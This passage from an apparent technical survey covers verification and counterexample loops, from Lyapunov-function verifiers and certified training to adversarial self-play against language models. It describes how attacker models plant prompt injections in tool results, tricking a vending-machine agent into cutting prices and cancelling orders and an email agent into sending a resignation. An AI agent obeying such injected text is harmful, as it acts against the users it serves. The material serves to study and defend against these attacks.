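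The training loop in *Hyperlyve* stops when every region passes. Stopping there gives a proof, but the paper doesn't prove that training will ever reach that point. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, instead search for counterexamples with gradient steps. They end the first stage of training once the violation rate is below 1% and the collection of counterexamples has stopped growing, then evaluate their controllers empirically.

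### The price of finding every violation

The next table shows how long three verifiers took to find violations in networks from early and late in training. The Lorenz system has three variables and is known for chaotic behaviour, but the researchers chose settings for which it settles down. A neural network controls the robot arm, which has two joints. The two rival verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, came first and second in the 2026 verification competition and ran on a GPU, while Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core CPU.

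| Network | α,β-CROWN, first violation | Vibecheck, first violation | Hyperlyve, first violation | Hyperlyve, all regions | Counterexamples from Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, early | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.4 s | 11.8 s | 221 |
| Lorenz, late | 47.3 s | 8.8 s | 2.7 s | 11.8 s | 1 |
| Robot arm, early | 2.6 s | 2.3 s | 2.4 s | 136.2 s | 545 |
| Robot arm, late | 3,159.7 s | over 1 hour | 13.2 s | 124.9 s | 1 |

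Early in training, violations are so common that every tool finds one within three seconds. Near the end, only one region still fails, and checking regions separately makes that region much easier to find.

The paper argues that a counterexample from every failing region is more valuable for training, but no ablation isolates this benefit by training the same network twice, once on all the counterexamples and once on only the first from each round. For the early robot-arm network, collecting all 545 counterexamples took 57 times as long as finding the first. For Boetius and colleagues' larger networks, stopping at the first violation was usually faster. Many of the 545 may also be redundant. In the two-variable example, the worst points of both failing quadrants require the same correction, $c > 9$.

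The complete runs, from training to proof, still compare well with other methods. Fossil and LyZNet are earlier tools that learn Lyapunov functions and check them with the solver dReal. Li and colleagues' two-stage method uses α,β-CROWN. The epidemic model tracks infections in a network of groups, with one variable per group.

| System | Variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
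|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Robot arm | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no valid proof | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic, 3 groups | 3 | 2.6 s | 150 s | – | 7 s |
| Epidemic, 10 groups | 10 | over 1 hour | – | – | 77 s |

These are averages over the runs that succeeded, and the tools use different kinds of network. Fossil was faster on the smallest epidemic models, but it timed out on those with eight or more groups. Hyperlyve reached ten dimensions, the most in the experiments. The arm has only four variables, yet it took almost the full hour, so the number of dimensions doesn't reliably predict difficulty.

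### Gaps around the target and at the edge of the box

Like Chang and colleagues' method, all four methods leave out a small area around the target. Even an exact verifier needs this gap, because rounding errors make it impossible to exclude only a single point. *Hyperlyve* leaves out states in which every variable is within one millionth of zero. The distance is about 0.0001 for Fossil, 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.1 for Li and colleagues, who measure it on a different scale. Strictly, such a proof shows that the system gets very close to the target and stays nearby, but not that it settles exactly there.

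Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, close this gap with a second proof. A solver checks every state outside a small ball around the target. Inside the ball, they approximate the system with a linear one, whose stability they can prove by calculation.

The outer edge of the box matters more. Suppose training produces $V = |x_1| + 10\,|x_2|$, which meets the conditions throughout the box. At $(10, 5)$, $V$ falls at a rate of 10, but $x_1$ grows at a rate of 40, so the system leaves the box at once. The proof doesn't cover what happens next. The theorem of Hu and colleagues gives the guarantee for starting states with $V(x) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is small enough that all such states lie inside the box. In the example, the largest usable $\delta$ is 10, and the states with $V \le 10$ make up only 5% of the box.

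*Hyperlyve* notes that its method covers the whole box, while LyZNet and Li and colleagues prove a smaller region of attraction. The two kinds of region aren't directly comparable, because a system that can leave the box may never reach its target, even though the conditions hold throughout the box.

### Why large systems are hard to verify

The paper also proves that both checks, for positivity and for decrease, are co-NP-complete. Being in co-NP means that every invalid candidate has a short counterexample that a computer can check quickly. A valid candidate may have no comparably short proof, so the verifier may have to work through all the regions. Being complete means that each check is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so a fast algorithm for either one would solve all of them quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, and every known exact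 method takes exponential time in the worst case.

The positivity check is easy once the verifier has the corners of every region, but there can be exponentially many regions. The decrease check can be hard even within one region. If $f$ is quadratic, the verifier must determine whether a quadratic function reaches zero somewhere in a region with flat sides, and this problem is hard enough on its own to prove that the decrease check is hard.

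The worst case is a poor guide to a particular network. In theory, the number of regions in a network with random weights grows roughly as $m^p/p!$, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $p$ the number of state variables. For the Lorenz network, with 48 neurons and three variables, the formula gives about 18,000 regions, and the verifier found 10,868. For the ten-variable epidemic model, the formula gives 17 million, but the trained network had only 107. In another test, the program listed 6.4 million regions of an eight-input network in under 16 minutes.

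A picture classifier has far more inputs. For 784 pixels and 10,000 neurons, the formula gives about $10^{1{,}200}$ regions, too many for any computer to list. A specification for a picture classifier therefore usually covers only small changes to particular pictures.

A verifier may also fail to finish on a single candidate. The theorem that *Hyperlyve* misses nothing assumes it can split regions without limit. If the highest rate of change in a region is exactly zero, the upper limit on it never drops below zero, and the splitting can continue forever unless the search hits the exact point. Hu and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for unbounded regions and functions such as sine, so no algorithm can settle every case.

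### Certified training

A network can meet its specification and still be very hard to verify, because the verifier's limits on the output may be much looser than the output's actual range. *Certified training* computes such a limit over a whole set of inputs during training and adjusts the network to lower it.

The two-variable example shows this with the simplest kind of limit, which bounds each term separately. Over the quadrant where both variables run from 0 to 10, the term $x_1x_2$ is at most 100, and $-x_1$ and $-c\,x_2$ are at most 0. The limit on the rate is therefore 100 for every positive $c$. This limit proves nothing, and training can't improve it because changing $c$ doesn't lower it.

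On just the square where both variables run from 9 to 10, the limit becomes $100 - 9 - 9c$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 10.1. A counterexample loop would find no violations here for any $c$ above 9, but certified training has to raise $c$ above about 10.1 for the proof to succeed. Halving the width of the square lowers the required $c$ to about 9.5. Smaller squares give tighter limits, but it takes many more of them to cover the box.

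*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that trains on small boxes which together cover all the states of interest. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box on which the limit is still above zero, along whichever variable gives the lowest loss. For a drone moving in two dimensions, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. The loss includes a small term for the worst point that a gradient attack finds in each box, so training still uses counterexamples. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN attempts a full proof, starting from the boxes that training produced.

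The table compares this method with the best earlier counterexample loop for the same task. In the second version of the drone problem, the controller has to estimate the drone's state from lidar readings. The last column gives the proven region of attraction as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues considered.

| Drone | Method | Training | Final proof | Total | Proven region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
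| State known | Counterexample loop | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 0.06% |
| State known | Certified training | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 1.0% |
| State estimated | Counterexample loop | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 0.0007% |
| State estimated | Certified training | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 0.1% |

The proven regions grew by factors of 16 and 164, though they still cover a tiny part of the box. This gain is clearer than the speedup that Shi and colleagues emphasise. The final proof was 80 times faster in the first case and 11 times faster in the second, but certified training moves much of the work into training, and in the first case the total time went up.

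Reusing the training boxes also mattered a lot, since without them the proof for the estimated-state drone hadn't finished after 12 hours. The two methods use different loss terms to enlarge the region of attraction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on limits instead of points.

Certified training doesn't guarantee success either. At the end of training, the limit was above zero on up to 6% of the boxes, and completing the proofs required further splitting. If the final proof fails, the developers can continue training. The largest system had eight input dimensions, and Shi and colleagues warn that the method may not work at all on systems with too many dimensions.

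Most earlier certified training was for image classifiers, where each limit covers slight alterations of one image. The resulting proof is narrower than a proof about a controller because it applies only to the images the verifier checked. For Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifier, the share of test images with a proof suggests how often a proof would succeed on similar new images, but each new image would need its own proof.

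### Machine-checked proofs about programs

Language models can now write proofs about ordinary software that used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzz test is a falsifier, so a test without crashes proves nothing about untried inputs.

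The project turned these tests into formal specifications, which require the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. Testing could not have covered every possible input, because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits.

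Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a program called Rocq checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an especially good use of language models. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so only the checker, a small piece of software, needs to be trustworthy.

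This process resembles a counterexample loop, with the library as the candidate. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), states that Claude, while constructing the proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Code with such a bug violates its specification, so the proof can't succeed until somebody fixes the code.

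Unlike a verifier that runs a complete search, a language model may find neither a proof nor a bug, which leaves the question open. The checker guarantees only that a finished proof is valid. The incomplete search doesn't matter once a loop has ended in a proof, because the proof is just as strong however the model found it.

### The model of the world

Each of these proofs applies to a mathematical model of a system. For a controller, the model is $f$, which Hu and colleagues estimate from measurements, assuming that the true $f$ is a weighted sum of terms from a list they chose in advance. If the list leaves out a term for friction, for example, the solver may prove that the controller works for a model that doesn't match the real robot. Hu and colleagues also give a version that allows for bounded measurement errors and covers every model consistent with the data, but it still requires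 the list to include the right terms.

For the software libraries, the model describes a RISC-V processor and the parts of Linux that a program uses. Claude's proofs concern the compiled machine code rather than the source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. Leip (2026) explains this for a similar project in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. But a compiler produces different machine code for each type of processor, so a proof about a RISC-V program doesn't automatically hold for the version that runs on the x86 processors in many laptops and servers. x86 is harder to model, and Leip announces what the project's developers believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux process on it.

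The formal model can also be further from the real program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how a developer at Anthropic asked a language model to translate existing code into Lean, a language for proofs, and obtained 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real. But a proof about the translation applies to the original only if the two behave alike, and the language model could have made a mistake in translating. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the formal model and the specification.

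### Requirements nobody wrote down

A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format meets a stronger specification, the published standard, which defines the correct output. Few programs have such a precise standard, so for most of them somebody would first have to define correct behaviour.

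A Lyapunov function leaves out requirements too. It shows that a drone settles at its target, but its conditions don't cover obstacles, so the drone could hit a wall on the way. Engineers could add a rule that keeps the drone out of certain states, but they would have to think of every obstacle.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines *logic bugs* as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. For example, a shop's website might let one customer read another's orders without any crash or memory error for an automated tool to detect. The verifier can return this flaw as a counterexample only after someone has written down who may read which orders.

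## Loops that end when the search finds nothing more

Most loops that train large models search with a falsifier, so they end when attacks stop working or the developers run out of time. Failed attacks don't prove that the model meets the specification on untried inputs, but they are evidence that it does. The strength of that evidence depends on how the searcher chose the attacks.

### Failure rates from random tests

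Suppose developers test a finished model on $n$ inputs, drawn independently at random, and find no violation. If the model failed on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of this clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. That chance drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, this upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%.

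Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that a treatment may be harmful even if no harm was observed, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. For a language model, the thoroughness of the search depends on the judge. If the judge catches only half of the violations, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

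The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, the one-parameter model outputs $\theta - x$ and must not go negative for any $x$ from 0 to 1. With $\theta = 0.999$, it fails on a thousandth of the inputs. A thousand random tests would miss the problem 37% of the time. A user with random inputs would rarely run into it, but an attacker could trigger it every time by choosing $x = 1$.

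### The scenario bound

The rule assumes that the model is finished before the tests begin. Once the developers correct the model on the test inputs, its success on those inputs says much less about others. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove a bound for this case. The learner draws $N$ constraints independently from some distribution and finds the best values of $d$ parameters that satisfy all of them. Its problem has to be convex. If $V$ is the probability that the solution violates a new constraint from the same distribution, then

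$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With one parameter, the right side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the rule for clean tests. In the running example, if the learner draws $N$ random inputs and picks the smallest $\theta$ that handles them all, $\theta$ equals the largest input drawn. The model fails on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs only if every draw was below $1-\varepsilon$, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So 3,000 random inputs again give 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%, even though the learner trained on all of them.

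With $d$ parameters, removing a constraint changes the solution for at most $d$ of the constraints. The others act much like fresh tests. In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, the learner uses three parameters to fit the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points. With 99.999% confidence, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from. With ten parameters and the same confidence, guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 1% takes 2,942 samples, and guaranteeing at most 0.1% takes 29,513.

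*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies this approach to neural networks that certify controllers. Training the whole network isn't a convex problem, so the method first trains it by any means and then solves again for some of the parameters by linear programming. It needs about $2(\ln(1/\delta) + d)/\varepsilon$ samples, where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the violation rate. A million parameters and a violation rate of 0.1% would require about two billion samples.

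Counterexamples from a search break the assumption of independent sampling, because the searcher picks each one in response to the current candidate. In the endless sequence of ever milder violations, the learner has corrected 98 counterexamples by the time it reaches $\theta = 0.49$, and the model still fails on 51% of inputs. If those 98 inputs had been random draws, the chance of a failure rate this high would have been less than one in $10^{30}$. An optimal verifier would have returned $x = 1$, and the loop would have ended after one correction. Chosen counterexamples can be much better or much worse than random ones, and the bound doesn't cover either case.

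### Choosing counterexamples from a random pool

Pick-to-Learn trains on chosen counterexamples and still gives a statistical guarantee. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the loop starts with a fixed pool of examples. Each round tests the current model on the whole pool, adds the example with the largest loss to the training set, and retrains. The loop stops when the model makes no errors on the examples it hasn't picked. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) states that the guarantee depends on the pool's examples being independent draws from one distribution.

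Anyone could rebuild the final model from the picked examples alone, so the rest can serve as tests. Suppose the loop picks $k$ examples out of $N$. If the model built from one particular set of $k$ fails more often than $\varepsilon$, the other $N-k$ examples all pass with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$. The calculation has to allow for every set the loop might have picked, which weakens the result. With a pool of 10,000 and ten picked examples, this simple argument gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.9%. If the loop picked 1,000, that limit rises to 30%.

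Pick-to-Learn uses the more refined bound from *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023). *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) applies the method to controllers. If the loop has picked the whole pool, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is 100%, which is no guarantee at all. A counterexample that also fixes many other failures therefore strengthens the guarantee as well as saving a round, because it leaves more of the pool for testing. The guarantee still covers only inputs that resemble the pool, and attackers don't draw their prompts from that pool.

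### Robust overfitting

A model that resists an attack on its training inputs may not resist the same attack on new inputs. In *robust overfitting*, an image classifier's accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while its accuracy on attacked test images falls. Training accuracy doesn't reflect this decline, so developers usually test saved versions of the classifier on held-out images and keep the best one.

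The best image classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 still misclassified about a quarter of attacked test photographs, though people could no longer recognise some of those. A loop for language models also leaves them vulnerable if its collection of attacks is small. Wallace and colleagues note that models can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in such a collection, which is why OpenAI trained a model to produce new attacks.

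### How GPT-Red trains

That model, GPT-Red, comes from the largest safety training run any developer has documented. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. GPT-Red trained at the same time as a group of defending models.

In each round, the attacker tries drafts on one of the defenders and then submits a final attack. It may write in only one place, usually a single tool response (such as a search result) or a few unimportant files. It sees the user's latest message and the original contents of that place. It has a terminal for writing programs and a second tool that inserts a draft attack, runs the defender and returns the result, often with the probabilities the defender gave to its words. The training program discards these trial runs and scores only the final attack.

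An invalid attack gets no reward. Programs and language models check validity, for example by confirming that the attack fits the format of the tool response it replaces. Even when a prompt injection is valid, the attacker and the defender can both go unrewarded, because the defender may resist the attack but fail at its original task.

Some of the training tasks are *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model. In these tasks, the attacker's reward rises and the defender's falls as the reply gets closer to a maximally harmful answer. The checks reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for something like a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new.

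Wallace and colleagues tested several parts of this design:

- **Trial runs.** An attacker that could refine its drafts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of attempts.
- **Training the attacker.** Defenders that trained against a self-play attacker became more robust on held-out tests, and did so faster, than defenders that faced an unchanging attacker, with or without trial runs.
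- **Training the defender.** Attackers that trained against an unchanging defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others.
- **Several defenders.** With a single defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When one attacker faced nine fixed defenders, many attacks that it found for one defender failed against the others, so it had learned to look for individual weaknesses.

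During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were better against almost every saved version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, using GPT-5.1 as the defender. Wallace and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios and the human testers broke 13%. Trial runs account for part of this lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had no trial runs and much better when it had them, though still worse than GPT-Red. The researchers add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

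GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red then generated attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. The table shows how often the resulting model failed in different tests.

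| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections in the contest scenarios | below 4% |
| Human attacks from the contest | none, after correcting one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | about 4% |
| Strong held-out attacks and held-out kinds of task | 11% to just under 50% |

Robustness improved greatly against both direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model in the chat and tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect injections, which are placed in material the model reads while doing a task. The attacks that imitate the model's reasoning had succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that over-refusal did not increase in tests, so the model didn't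 become robust by refusing legitimate requests.

### What a failure rate of 0.05% means

If every attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

With 10,000 attempts, the probability would exceed 99%. At a success rate of 4%, the upper limit for indirect injections, 17 attempts would give the attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The indirect injection test did not include the other safeguards around the model, so attacks on the complete product should succeed less often.

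Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose one scenario in 2,000 is always vulnerable and the others never are. The average failure rate is again 0.05%, but an attacker in a safe scenario gains nothing by trying again, and one who knows about the vulnerable scenario succeeds every time. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which raises their chances of success.

The 0.05% is an average over GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues don't report results for an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. Such an attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

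### What self-play can secure

Self-play is a game in which the defender tries to minimise the success of the best attack available to its opponent:

$$\min_\theta \max_{a \in A} \ \mathrm{success}(\theta, a)$$

Here $A$ contains the attacks that the attacking model can produce. If training reached a perfect solution with a value of zero, no attack in $A$ would work, but attacks outside $A$ still might. Suppose the attacker in the one-parameter example can't produce any $x$ above 0.9. The learner stops at $\theta = 0.9$ because the attacker can't find any more failures, but the model still fails for every input between 0.9 and 1.

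Real training may not find the best attack in $A$ either. The attacker learns from its successes in small steps, so it may never try some attacks it is able to write. Training may also fail to converge when the attacker and the model take turns responding to each other's last move, as Balcan and colleagues proved for a linear classifier.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the defender trained mainly against readable prompts. The researchers then attacked it with methods that adapt to their target. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG uses gradients to build a short string that may look like gibberish. The table gives attack success rates.

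| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Trained attacker from AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender was by far the best against readable attacks, but GCG broke it slightly more often than it broke Self-RedTeam's. GCG had succeeded 61.6% of the time against the original model, so some of the protection carried over to GCG attacks.

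### Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost 97% of its games to an attacker that amateurs can beat. In this *cyclic* attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around one of its opponent's groups and fails to detect that the opponent is about to capture the ring. Go should be a favourable case for self-play, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, nobody disputes who won, and the best programs play far better than any human.

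KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this stopped the original attacker, but that the attacker won 47% of its games after it was trained further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The "visits" in the table measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

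| Defence | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Positions from the attack, early version | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | New, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Same, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
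| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is a counterexample loop. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Testing it only against known attacks would therefore have made the problem look almost solved. The new attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

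In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did relatively badly against the version of KataGo they had trained to beat. A loop that stopped when the search found little could have ended in any of those rounds. But the attacker from round nine beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the weaker attackers had got stuck in training, and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the last version.

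Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human player. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings in general. The defence did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched more, the new attacker's success rate fell to 4%, and training the attacker further didn't raise it.

No later experiment appears to have tested a stronger defence for Go. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against many more attacks, which would require a faster way to find them, because their attackers had used 18 times as much computation as the defence. They also suggested methods that maintain a population of strategies. The Go results show that a defender can beat every attacker in its own training and still lose to a new one. GPT-Red's loop won't necessarily fail this way, because it follows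 both of Tseng and colleagues' suggestions to some extent.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Language models have shown the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. They tailored each attack to the defence and set no tight limit on computation. Their automated attacks proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next prompts. More than 500 people also searched for attacks in a contest. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded over 90% of the time.

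Three of the defences had trained the model on adversarial examples. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, a standard set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request in HarmBench. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four separate programs for detecting attacks, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

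Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences to early adversarial training for images, which used weak or precomputed attacks. They note that only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in that search. GPT-Red's loop searches during training, so these results aren't direct evidence against it, but they are a good reason to doubt any low failure rate that comes from a fixed list of attacks.

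The best automated attacker can also miss what people find. On a selection of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. GPT-Red, by contrast, did far better than people. But it is a newer and much more heavily trained attacker, and the two studies counted human success differently, so we can't tell from these results which kind of tester is better. Nasr and colleagues think a good evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

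### OpenAI's browser agent

A company can run the loop for as long as its product is in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for an agent that reads web pages, clicks, and types for its user. An automated attacker searches for prompt injections by trying them on a simulated copy of the agent. In one case, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

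When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for ways to change the monitoring and other safeguards. The company had already released one retrained agent to all users. It can also copy techniques it sees real attackers use and add them to the loop.

OpenAI doesn't promise that the loop will make the system secure. It says "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging", and expects nobody will ever fully solve the problem, just as nobody has fully solved online scams. It aims to make attacks harder and more costly.

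### The case for and against relying on the loop

The developers have some advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from users, and OpenAI can spend far more on computation than most criminals. If OpenAI finds an attack first, it can train the agent to resist that attack before anyone is harmed. Each correction may also make the next attack more expensive, as it did in Go at high search levels. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the cost of their attacks, but it matters to a criminal with a limited budget.

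An attacker can wait until developers release a model and then adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that optimises prompt injections against whatever defence it faces, makes this point about detectors. Developers can train a detector on the attacks that AutoDojo finds, but AutoDojo can then run again on the improved detector. Developers also have to find every weakness, because an attacker needs only one.

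How much to rely on the loop therefore depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. Suppose attackers make a million attempts, and training lowers their success rate from 5% to 0.05%, so that successes fall from 50,000 to 500. If each success costs one user a small sum, the training has prevented 99% of the damage. But it has made almost no difference if one success is enough to leak a database that every user depends on, since 500 attacks still succeed.

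Limiting what the agent can do after an attack has fooled it helps with harm of the second kind. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check its requests for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. In AutoDojo's tests, the strongest defences were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the inputs to an agent's actions may come from. Such a restriction could stop an agent from sending money to an account number it found in an email, even if the agent didn't recognise the email as an attack.
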